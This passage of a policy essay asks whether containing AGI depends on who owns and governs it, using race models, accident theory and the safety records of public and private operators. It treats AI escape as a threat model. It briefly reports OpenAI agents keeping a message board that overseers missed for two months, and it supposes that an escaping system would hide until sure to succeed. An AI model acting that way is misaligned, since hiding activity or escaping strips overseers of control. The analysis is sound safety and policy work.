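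Other socialists criticise the plan, or nationalisation in general, because they think governance matters a lot. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) takes up the scholar Cecilia Rikap's point that ownership is not the same as control, and the question of who would decide how AI develops. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a Trotskyist publication, predicts that the state would become a "junior partner" to the same executives and that the plan would tie the companies more closely to the military. John Case's *Nationalization* (2026), on the Communist Party USA's website, lists loss of human control among the threats from AI, but Case thinks a takeover by one country is the wrong response to an international problem and might even strengthen competition between nations.

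None of these critics wants to leave AI with its present owners. The Jacobin article on democratising AI calls for democratic public ownership, the World Socialist Web Site calls for the companies to be expropriated and put under workers' control, and Case wants AI governed internationally. They would probably reject the objection that containment does not depend on governance, because they expect the results to depend on who governs AI. Only the claim that the harm comes from AI itself supports the objection.

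### Whether technical and moral questions come apart

Alignment researchers have argued for years about a similar separation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google's DeepMind, distinguishes the technical problem of making an AI system reliably follow some set of values from the normative problem of deciding which values those should be. He argues that the two are "not orthogonal but rather related", and doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers could solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values people choose later.

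Gabriel's main reason is that a method of building AI may suit some values better than others. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. This resembles utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much happiness as they can. It fits less well with a theory of rights, under which nobody may do certain things to a person, however much good would result. An engineer who chose reinforcement learning might therefore have already made part of the moral choice. Gabriel was writing before today's chatbots, which learn a good deal about rights and duties from text, so his example may now be more useful as a warning than as a prediction.

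Technical methods also depend on choices about values. Some researchers hoped to avoid choosing values by having a system learn them from examples of good conduct. Gabriel replies that someone would still have to decide whose conduct to copy, and whether to leave out people who behave badly.

Two more recent papers support his view. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the research, argues that the division is convenient for narrowing a paper's scope but hides how the parts interact. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that alignment is "not merely a technical problem" because the usual definition leaves open whose values count.

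Gabriel's argument applies only partly to containment. Containment depends less on moral theory than alignment does, because "no data leaves through this connection" means the same thing to a utilitarian and to a believer in rights. But Gabriel's sort of reasoning still casts doubt on a simple thesis for containment, which would say that engineers can build the barriers first and leave politicians to decide later who should run the laboratory. The choice of barrier would already favour one kind of operator. A sealed building with no network connection suits a secret government project but would be nearly useless to a company that sells AI to millions of customers over the internet.

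*The second system problem*, by the blogger dynomight, separates the technical problem of building safe AI from the political problem of preventing unsafe AI. Even if a careful team works out how to build safe AI, a careless team can still build an unsafe one, so somebody also has to prevent that, perhaps through regulation, secrecy or limits on hardware. These measures "seem orthogonal to the technical problem of alignment", dynomight writes, and may be harder to achieve. Defenders of the independence objection may not like the conclusion that, if the two problems are separate, solving the technical one leaves the political one unsolved.

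One possible way to avoid relying on governments is to build a guardian AI that stops dangerous rivals. But dynomight points out that a guardian shut in a box could not prevent another AI from stealing nuclear launch codes. The stricter the guardian's containment, the less it could do about other AI systems, and the more people would have to rely on governments.

### Containment as something an organisation does

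Another reply to the logical claim is that it misdescribes what has to be contained. Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) treats safety as an emergent property, meaning a property of a whole system and not of any of its parts. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens and closes, but cannot say whether it is safe without knowing what plant it is in.

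Leveson, who teaches at MIT, gives the example of a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the water that cooled it. The programmers had programmed it to respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving all the controls as they were. It received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when it had only begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and held the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air, although every component had worked as specified.

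The claim that a sandbox contains a model means little without a description of the model's tasks, the rest of the network and the people who answer the alarms.

Leveson also argues that defences tend to weaken when managers are under pressure to save money. At Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, managers turned off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce. No single decision made the plant deadly. In December 1984 a leak there caused what Leveson calls the worst industrial accident in history, although a similar leak the year before had not been catastrophic. A safety case for AGI could go out of date in the same way if, for example, the laboratory halved its night shift months after the case was made.

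For this reason, Leveson's account of plant safety covers managers, regulators and legislators as well as machinery. None of this shows that public owners do better. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes similar pressure at NASA, a public agency.

A defender of the logical claim can answer that "the system" includes the staff, the budget, the alarms and the maintenance schedule, so containment is still a fact about the system. This is a fair answer, but owners and regulators control the staff, budget and maintenance schedule. The claim stays true only because the system now includes much of what people mean by governance.

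### Perrow's case for abandoning some systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are "normal", meaning that nobody can prevent all of them. They occur in systems that are complex, so small failures can combine in ways no designer foresaw, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes how four failures combined at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four separately. Together, the failures produced misleading readings. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

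Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, recalls concluding that if a complex and tightly coupled system could also cause a catastrophe, "perhaps it should not exist". An AGI system working at high speed with thousands of copies of itself would seem to fit this description. Perrow's conclusion is close to the exclusion argument, but it applies to every owner, because the danger comes from the design and remains however hard people try to prevent it. His conclusion therefore supports the normative claim.

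Yet he did not think design explained most of the disasters he studied. He blamed bad management for Bhopal, Chernobyl and the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, where the operating company ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Management mattered at both state-owned Chernobyl and privately owned Fukushima, but two cases are too few to tell whether one type of owner manages better.

Perrow also identified a problem that any operator of AGI would face. Someone at the top needs to be able to shut everything down at once when trouble spreads fast, but the people closest to the machinery also need the freedom to act, because they are the ones who can understand failures that interact in surprising ways. He doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at the same time. OpenAI seems to have had this problem in 2026, when one of its teams noticed its agents' message board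 long before anyone with the authority to act understood what it meant.

Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one remedy, adding backup devices, which does make a system more complex. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design, or separate the parts so that a failure in one cannot spread. For instance, an AI laboratory could run each agent on its own isolated machine, which would be less efficient than sharing one. How much efficiency to give up for how much safety is not an engineering question.

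### Someone has to choose the acceptable risk

Alvin Weinberg, a former director of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called a question "trans-scientific" if scientists can inform the answer but cannot supply it. Dulac and colleagues put the choice of an acceptable risk in this category.

Suppose the evidence shows that an AGI system has at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year of escaping. A regulator who tolerates a one-in-1,000 chance will approve it, and one who tolerates only a one-in-a-million chance will refuse, even if they agree on every technical detail. Whether the containment is good enough therefore depends not only on facts about the system but also on a limit that somebody with authority has to choose.

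Demonstrated containment depends on governance in another way, because a government agency can be an outside judge of OpenAI's AGI but hardly of the government's own. The same building, system and test results could therefore count as a demonstration for OpenAI but not for the government. So the claim that containment is logically independent of governance holds for containment itself but fails for demonstrated containment, which is what the exclusion argument requires. A state could solve this problem by submitting to judges it does not control, such as foreign inspectors, but a secret military project is unlikely to invite them.

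### Keeping copies from other states

Containment covers a system's copies as well as the original, so a laboratory also has to prevent theft. A thief would want the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. With these and enough computers, the thief could run the model without the original safeguards.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, a think tank with long ties to the American military, lists 38 ways to steal a laboratory's model weights and defines five levels of security. The lowest level would stop amateurs, and the highest would withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. According to the report, reaching the highest level would take years and probably require help from national security agencies. These agencies know things about foreign spies that companies do not, and can vet staff more thoroughly.

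If RAND is right, a private laboratory might be unable to contain AGI without the state, however good its engineers are. That would be a problem for both the exclusion argument and the objection to it. A government that refused all involvement until a company had demonstrated containment might be withholding help the company needed to demonstrate it.

But a state can protect a laboratory without owning it. The United States already guards the secrets of the private companies that make its fighter aircraft. A state could help secure an AI laboratory on similar terms and still decline to build or own AGI, though the more involved its officials became, the closer they would come to directing the work.

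### Technologies that need a particular kind of authority

Langdon Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, gives the most direct argument against separating technology from politics. He thinks some technologies are inherently political because people who adopt them must also adopt certain arrangements of power. In the strong version of this idea, a technology requires a political arrangement as a car requires wheels, which is a practical rather than logical necessity. In the weaker version, the technology only suits the arrangement, as solar panels may suit a decentralised society without requiring one.

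Winner's clearest example of a requirement is the atom bomb. A bomb is so deadly that a strict chain of command must control it, closed to any influence that might make its use unpredictable. "The internal social system of the bomb must be authoritarian", he writes, whether the country around it is a democracy or a dictatorship.

Winner agrees that some things do not depend on who owns a technology. He cites Friedrich Engels, who in 1872 asked anarchists to imagine that workers had taken over the cotton mills. Engels argued that the steam engines would still set the pace and somebody would still have to give orders. For Winner, the technology itself dictates how people must organise around it. If he is right about AGI, containing it might be independent of ownership and still require a particular kind of governance. The objection conflates ownership with governance when it moves from "who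 owns it does not matter" to "how people govern it does not matter".

Winner also asks whether the requirements extend beyond the plant, using plutonium as an example. If power stations used it widely as fuel, terrorists might steal some, and governments would want to prevent that with background checks, informers and wiretaps. He quotes the legal scholar Russell Ayres, who predicted that after a theft the case for turning the country upside down to recover the plutonium would be overwhelming.

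An escaped or stolen AGI system could create even stronger pressure. The police might want to search any computer large enough to run it, and they could never be sure they had found every copy. Winner remarks that a ship needs a captain at sea but only a caretaker at the dock. A switched-off AGI would need more than a caretaker, because a thief could still copy its stored weights.

It is less clear that AGI requires a rigid hierarchy, as the bomb does. Winner observed that appeals to practical necessity, such as "that's no way to run a railroad", can override claims about liberty, justice or equality. He left open whether large industries need rigid hierarchies, since some car factories in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia had tried other methods. The officers of an AGI project would have obvious reasons to say that containment required secrecy and obedience, and outsiders should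 ask for evidence. OpenAI's agents went unrecognised for two months partly because information did not reach the right people, and more secrecy could have made that worse.

### Suleyman's wider meaning of containment

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, includes governance in his definition of containment. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), he uses the term for society's overall ability to monitor, restrict and, if necessary, shut down a technology. His definition covers physical isolation, technical safety research, audits, regulation, treaties and new forms of company ownership.

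The claim that containment does not logically depend on governance is false in Suleyman's sense of "containment". A country with perfect sandboxes and no AI laws would not have contained AI, because the next company could build a worse sandbox. His usage is helpful for thinking about AI as a whole, since it covers dynomight's careless second team. It is less helpful for deciding whether one laboratory is safe, because a laboratory could still leak in a country with excellent laws.

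Under the wider meaning, the exclusion argument would also require a state to show that it had effective laws and treaties, as well as secure machines, before it could build AGI. This requirement need not be circular, since a state can pass laws and sign treaties without building AGI. But it would probably delay a state project much longer than the narrower test would, and a rival that ignored the test would keep working during the delay.

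### What survives of the objection

A little probability theory shows how containment can be distinct from ownership by definition and still depend on it in fact. Suppose that a laboratory's practices, including its barriers, staffing and monitoring, are either careful or careless. Then for either kind of owner:

Pr(contained | owner) = Pr(contained | careful) × Pr(careful | owner) + Pr(contained | careless) × Pr(careless | owner)

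The formula assumes that ownership does not affect containment once a laboratory's practices are fixed. The logical claim is right to that extent. For the causal claim to hold as well, either public and private owners must be equally likely to run careful laboratories, or care must have no effect on containment.

In an invented example, careful laboratories contain their systems 99% of the time and careless ones 90% of the time, whoever owns them. If 80% of public laboratories and 50% of private ones are careful, the chance of failure is 2.8% for a public laboratory and 5.5% for a private one. Public ownership nearly halves the risk in this case, even though it is not part of the engineering. If the 80% and the 50% were swapped, the private laboratory would be safer. We cannot work out from a definition of containment which figures are closer to the truth, so the causal claim has to be tested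 against the record of real operators.

The normative claim holds up best. It refutes the view that the state should be forbidden to build uncontained AGI while companies remain free to build it, at least if the reason is the danger of escape. But a rule can bind everyone equally while some people have additional reasons to obey it. A police officer who steals does the same wrong as any other thief and also betrays a public trust. Similarly, a state that built uncontained AGI would endanger people just as a company would, but it would also have made them pay for the AGI, and it might have appointed the officials who declared it safe.

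## Whether public or private control changes the chance of containment

Changing who owns AI laboratories could change how hard they race one another and how carefully people run and inspect them. Nobody has run an AGI laboratory, public or private, so the evidence on both points is indirect. It comes from game-theory models of races and from the long safety records of operators of power stations, waterworks and nuclear reactors.

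### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk depends directly only on the winner's safety level.

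How much risk a team will take depends partly on its enmity towards its rivals, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it does not mind who wins when e is 0 and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The risk also depends on μ, the maximum capability a team can have. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability usually decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

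In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose there are n teams with the same safety level s, and one of them considers lowering s by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival that is just as safe is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. This costs it ε/n.

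Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens when s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, cutting corners does not pay and the risk is zero. With μ set at 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Moderate enmity (e = 0.5) | Maximum enmity (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
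| 5 | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 90% |

Nobody has measured μ or e for real laboratories, so these are not forecasts, but they illustrate why a crowded race is dangerous. A team with many rivals would probably have lost anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

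Teams can take bigger risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. If every team can see the others' capabilities, the chance of disaster at maximum enmity rises from 50% to 67% for two teams and from 80% to 83% for five. A leader who sees a rival close behind will cut back on safety to stay ahead.

More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take big risks in these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

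### What a merger under the state would change

In this model, ownership is not a variable, so a state that took over several laboratories would change the risk only by changing the number of teams, the enmity between them or what they know about each other.

Suppose four American laboratories and one Chinese laboratory are racing, with e at 0.5 and μ at 1, and nobody knows anyone's capability. The chance of disaster is 60%. If the American government merged its four laboratories, two teams would remain, and at the same level of enmity the risk would fall to zero. But the Chinese government might find an American state project more threatening than four companies. If e rose to 1 as a result, the risk would be 50%, and most of the benefit of merging would be lost. If there had been only two American laboratories, the same merger and rise in enmity would have increased the risk from 33% to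 50%. The risk depends on n multiplied by e, so a merger helps only if it reduces the number of teams by a larger factor than it increases the enmity. This is a problem for proposals for a single national project, since many of their supporters want one in order to beat a foreign rival, which could increase enmity.

A private merger would work just as well as a public one. If OpenAI bought Anthropic, there would be one fewer team, the same as if the Treasury had bought both and combined them. The Sanders ownership bill would leave the number of teams unchanged, because the Treasury would own half of each company while the companies went on competing.

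States can also reduce enmity without owning the companies that build AGI. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. Bostrom's later plan for AGI companies with shareholders all over the world might have a similar effect, since foreign shareholders would gain if the companies succeeded.

Armstrong and colleagues assume in their model that any team can achieve complete safety if it is willing to go slowly enough. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that nobody knows how to contain AGI, in which case even a laboratory with no rivals could lose control of it.

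### Whether a public owner has more to lose

An owner that bears more of the damage from a disaster has more reason to prevent one, which is probably the best theoretical argument for expecting a public owner to be more careful. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose success would add $1 trillion to a company's value, while a disaster would wipe out the $1 trillion it is already worth. Its shareholders would gain on average at any risk of disaster below 50%. A government that stood to gain $10 trillion, but counted a loss of $1,000 trillion to its citizens, would refuse any risk above about 1%.

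This may not hold in a race, however. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) studies two rivals, which could be companies or countries, deciding when to deploy AGI. If deployment by either creates a 10% chance of a global disaster, a rival that waits while the other deploys faces the same 10% risk without any chance of the prize. The disaster is equally likely either way, so it gives neither rival a reason to wait. Because of this "cancellation effect", as Tan calls it, both could rush to deploy AGI even when the expected result is a loss for everyone, and making the disaster worse would not slow them down.

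The effect depends on the rival going ahead anyway. Tan contrasts this with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players decide whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster would exceed the winner's gain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can advance, slow down or pause while safety research progresses at a steady rate. When the firms are level, they both pause as long as their AI is not too far ahead of safety, but they race once it is. Private owners might therefore hold back out of self-interest, but only if they start early enough.

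A pause is also harder to maintain if firms can hide what they have built. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that ignorance makes a race safer. Both can be true if secrecy leads rivals who are already racing to take fewer risks but makes it harder for rivals to trust each other's promises to stop. A classified state project would probably be more secretive than a company that sells its models to the public, so the effect of its secrecy would depend on whether rivals were racing or trying to agree to a pause.

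Countries may face a similar choice. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that races has an 85% chance of building superintelligence safely if it wins, while a moratorium avoids the danger. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. Suppose two evenly matched countries are observing a moratorium, and breaking it would give either an 80% chance of winning. If W is 0.2, keeping to the moratorium is worth 0.9 and breaking it 0.84. If W is 0.8, keeping to it is worth 0.6 and breaking it 0.72. So a moratorium could suit both countries, but probably not if they expect the winner to dominate the world.

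Many officials do expect that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. An official who thinks this way will not apply the 1% limit, however much the citizens have to lose.

Tan proposes two remedies. Governments could make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, or the winner could be bound in advance to share the prize. Liability seems better suited to companies than to states. A legislature can make OpenAI post a bond or buy insurance before it deploys anything, but no court could easily make the United States or China do the same. Sharing the prize could work for either companies or states.

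### A careful developer among careless ones

A state could also build its own safe AGI to compete with private ones, much as Schneier and Nathan Sanders's AI Public Option would do with today's models. The economist Joshua Gans has studied a private version of this idea, in which a safety-minded developer competes with firms that only want profit.

Gans (2025), in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, assumes that the risks of AGI are real, but that safe AGI products are possible and some funders are willing to pay for them even at the expense of profit. Even under these favorable assumptions, the developer they fund cannot minimize the harm from its rivals' unrestricted products. Once both kinds of product are on sale, it could draw customers away from the unrestricted ones only at a "prohibitive financial cost". Profit-seeking firms can foresee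 this, so the careful developer does not deter them from building AGI.

Suppose safety restrictions make a product worth $100 a year less to each of a billion users. To compete, its developer would have to undercut its rivals by a total of $100 billion a year, and they could respond by lowering their own prices.

In an earlier version, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, Gans concluded that the careful developer would have "neither the incentive nor ability" to limit its rivals' sales. In the published version, the developer can do so at enormous expense. The difference matters for a state, because taxpayers can bear costs that would bankrupt a charity. But a state can also forbid the unrestricted products, which is much cheaper. It doesn't need to own a laboratory to do that, so Gans's result is a better argument for regulation than for public AGI.

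Companies that are careful now may not stay careful. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will drift towards maximising profit despite the corporate structures their founders designed to prevent it. Supporters of public ownership would say that a laboratory without private investors would not face pressure to maximise profit, but the safety records of existing public bodies suggest that it might face other pressures instead.

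### Public and private polluters

The best statistical comparison of public and private operators comes from American environmental law. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared publicly and privately owned facilities that do the same job under the same federal rules. The Clean Air Act sample covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and public bodies owned 11% of the power plants and 18% of the hospitals. The Safe Drinking Water Act sample covered 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people, and public bodies owned 89% of them.

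Konisky and Teodoro used regression to separate the effect of ownership from other influences, such as a facility's size, its past violations, its state and the poverty of the surrounding county. They found that public facilities broke the rules more often:

| Type of violation | Extra violations at public facilities | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean-air rules | 1 percentage point | 9% |
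| High-priority breach of clean-air rules | 1 percentage point | 20% |
| Health violation at a water utility | 0.02 a year | 14% |
| Monitoring violation at a water utility | 0.18 a year | 29% |

The relative increases are small in absolute terms. Just over 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke clean-air rules in a typical year, so a 9% increase means about one more facility breaking the rules in every hundred.

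The figure for monitoring is the most relevant to containment. A utility commits a monitoring violation if, for example, its staff fail to take water samples on time or to report a problem quickly. A polluted river that the managers did not choose can cause health violations, but monitoring is almost entirely their responsibility. Poor monitoring was also part of what went wrong at OpenAI, a private company, in 2026.

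Regulators were about 20% less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital than a private one for breaking clean-air rules. They also seemed slightly less likely to use other formal penalties against public ones, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Konisky and Teodoro explain both results politically. A private firm can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while the manager of a public utility has to persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes. Fines are less useful against public bodies because the public ends up paying them. In a summary for policymakers in *Environmental Regulation*, Teodoro and Konisky (2015) point out that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the US Navy out of business.

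A public body can also ask politicians to change the rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court cases over whether environmental law allowed it to build the Tellico Dam, and eventually got an exemption from Congress. A national AGI laboratory that failed a safety review could seek a similar exemption, and it would have a stronger argument than the dam's builders if a foreign rival seemed to be ahead. The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

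Public hospitals and utilities sometimes take on work that private ones avoid, and the study's regressions can only partly correct for that. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large polluter, public facilities still seemed to do worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They think this is because the facilities were too varied to compare. Konisky also warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). The study is good evidence that ownership can affect how well an operator follows safety rules, but much weaker evidence that private ownership is safer in general.

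### What happened when reactors changed hands

If private owners follow rules better because they fear losing money, the same fear might tempt them to skimp on safety. American nuclear power provides a test. Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged prices that regulators set to cover their costs, whereas the new owners had to sell electricity at market prices.

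Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at reactors that changed hands with changes at those that did not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected the whole industry. Safety improved at the reactors that changed hands, with fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure for workers. These reactors also ran more of the time. Davis and Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that output rose about 10% after deregulation and consolidation.

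Hausman suggests that both improvements had the same cause. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever an incident shuts it down. Under the old system, a utility could recover much of its costs from customers, so it had less reason to worry about shutdowns.

But after correcting what they considered problems with Hausman's data and methods, Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, found a much weaker effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in the same journal. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, the sales do not seem to have made reactors more dangerous, as some policymakers had feared they would.

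This is a comparison of regulated prices and market competition rather than of public and private ownership, since most of the utilities that sold reactors already had private shareholders. It is relevant to AGI because it shows that the profit motive does not always work against safety.

The profit motive probably favoured safety here because a strong regulator could shut down an unsafe plant. Hausman cautions that the result might not hold under weaker rules, or for a plant about to close permanently. An owner who expects no future profits has little reason to pay for repairs. Laboratories racing to build AGI may be more like the plant about to close, because a company that expects to lose everything by coming second will not worry much about next year's profits.

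### Leaks from state laboratories

Laboratories that study dangerous germs are a closer parallel to an AGI laboratory than a waterworks is, because their main job is to keep something from getting out. Several state laboratories have let germs escape.

The deadliest known case was in the Soviet Union, where anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the military's responsibility was not acknowledged until President Boris Yeltsin did so in 1992.

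In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, a viral disease of cattle, broke out on farms near Pirbright in southern England. A publicly funded research institute nearby shared a site and a drainage system with Merial, a private vaccine maker. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old pipes. Merial was the more likely source because it grew far more of the virus than the institute did, but the institute owned the pipes. People at both organizations had known for years that the drains needed work but had not agreed on who should pay. The agriculture ministry both licensed the site and funded work there. An official review later recommended giving the inspections to the Health and Safety Executive, a separate agency.

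Federal laboratories in the United States had a series of accidents in 2014. In June, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, because one of its laboratories had not killed the bacteria properly before sending them to other laboratories. In July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the main campus of the National Institutes of Health. The CDC then disclosed that another of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a mild flu virus with a deadly strain of bird flu and shipped it to the Department of Agriculture. Nobody is known to have fallen ill from any of these accidents.

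None of these cases has a private comparison group. States do most of the work with the most dangerous germs, so we should expect most of the worst leaks to come from their laboratories, even if they are very careful. The only two laboratories allowed to keep smallpox, one American and one Russian, both belong to governments. A clean record at a few private laboratories would not show whether private control is safer either. If five of them had no leaks in a decade, that would still be consistent with each having up to a 45% chance of a leak in that time.

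The cases show that state control is not enough to contain a hazard. Sverdlovsk also illustrates a danger that is greater under state ownership, because a government can hide an accident behind military secrecy and use its authority to support a false explanation, while a company that tried to do the same would risk a police investigation.

### When the owner is also the regulator

The US government has already made one agency responsible for both promoting a dangerous technology and keeping it safe. After Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to both help the industry grow and regulate it. By the early 1970s, critics accused the commission of putting growth first. Some of its own scientists doubted that the emergency cooling systems would prevent a meltdown if a reactor lost its normal water supply, and complained that their superiors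 had discouraged them from saying so.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and the nuclear weapons plants. The NRC is not responsible for the industry's growth, and it describes part of its job as making sure that economic pressure does not reduce safety margins at nuclear plants.

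The weapons plants, however, remained under the agency that needed their products. The government owned them and private contractors ran them, largely without outside regulation of nuclear safety. In June 1989, the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a plant in Colorado, over suspected environmental crimes. Its contractor, Rockwell International, later pleaded guilty and paid an $18.5 million fine. Secrecy and Cold War pressure may explain the poor conditions just as well as public ownership does. But a government AGI project would probably have secrecy and pressure too, so Rocky Flats may be a better guide to such a project than a civilian reactor is.

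Schneier and Nathan Sanders warn that a financial stake would create a further conflict, because the state would want the AI companies to grow. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security, gives the example of Nvidia doubling in value from $5 trillion to $10 trillion. The fund's stake would double too, so its managers could be expected to support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Schneier and Nathan Sanders say American public pension funds already put returns ahead of the public interest.

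The sums could be large enough to affect safety decisions. If a pause in AI development cut the value of the companies by a fifth, Senator Sanders's proposed $7 trillion fund would lose $1.4 trillion on paper, or four years of its planned payments to the public. Voters who relied on those payments might well oppose the pause. The conflict would be weaker if the fund's managers had no influence over the safety regulator, as the 1974 reform tried to ensure for nuclear power. But Congress and the president would still answer to the same voters for both the fund and AI safety.

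The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, worries that government control would let companies capture the state. It quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry comes to equate the public interest with that of the industry's existing companies. Kahn later ran the agency that regulated American airlines, decided that the problem could not be fixed there, and helped to abolish the agency. R Street also objects to the Trump administration's intervention at US Steel, which Wilkins and Tucker count as a success. Both sides therefore agree that a stake gives officials real influence, but R Street fears they would use it for political ends.

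Most of R Street's case has little to do with containment. R Street argues that state control would slow innovation, weaken the United States against its rivals and threaten free speech. Some of its objections could even count in favour of state control. It objects that nationalisation would require extensive reviews and licensing, but readers who want containment demonstrated may welcome such reviews. Its ideal of many firms competing freely is also close to the situation that is usually most dangerous in the race model. Khanna (2026), who also opposes nationalisation, concedes in *Who should own AI?* that nationalising the leading labs might make AI safer, but very likely slower and less capable as well.

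### How much of this applies to AGI

Konisky and Teodoro's findings count against the general claim that ownership makes no difference to safety. But they argue that private firms follow the rules more closely because they have more to fear from a regulator. That advantage could disappear if AI companies face weaker rules than power stations do, or expect to escape punishment.

Minor violations are also an uncertain predictor of catastrophes. Hausman had to assume that a reactor with fewer small incidents is less likely to have a disastrous one. That assumption is reasonable for reactors, because small faults can combine into a large accident. It is weaker for AGI, because a system trying to escape might cause no trouble until it was sure to succeed.

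The measured effects of ownership are also small compared with what containment requires. If a private laboratory had a 1% chance of losing control of AGI and a public one's risk were 20% higher, the public laboratory's risk would be 1.2%, and both would be far above one in a million. Racing could matter much more. In the model's simplest case, with moderate enmity, going from five teams to three cuts the risk from 60% to 33%, whoever owns them.

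The causal claim that AGI is equally likely to be contained under public or private ownership is therefore probably false if taken exactly, but nobody knows which owner would do better. A public takeover might make containment more likely if it ended a race between domestic laboratories and left inspections to an independent body. It would probably make containment less likely if it alarmed a foreign rival and let the laboratory inspect itself. The evidence does not support nationalising AI laboratories for containment alone, nor does it show that a state laboratory would be more dangerous than OpenAI's.

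## Reasons for the state to build AGI before containment is shown

A government might want to build AGI even if public control does nothing to contain it. The government may not trust private owners with something so dangerous, or it may expect another country to build AGI first. It may also believe that nobody can learn to contain AGI without building it.

### Danger as a reason for public control

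In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that billionaires should not be allowed to own AI, just as few people would let them own a nuclear weapon. He calls AI a "weapon of mass destruction" in the hands of oligarchs, and cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He also attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted. By his account, regulators would block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

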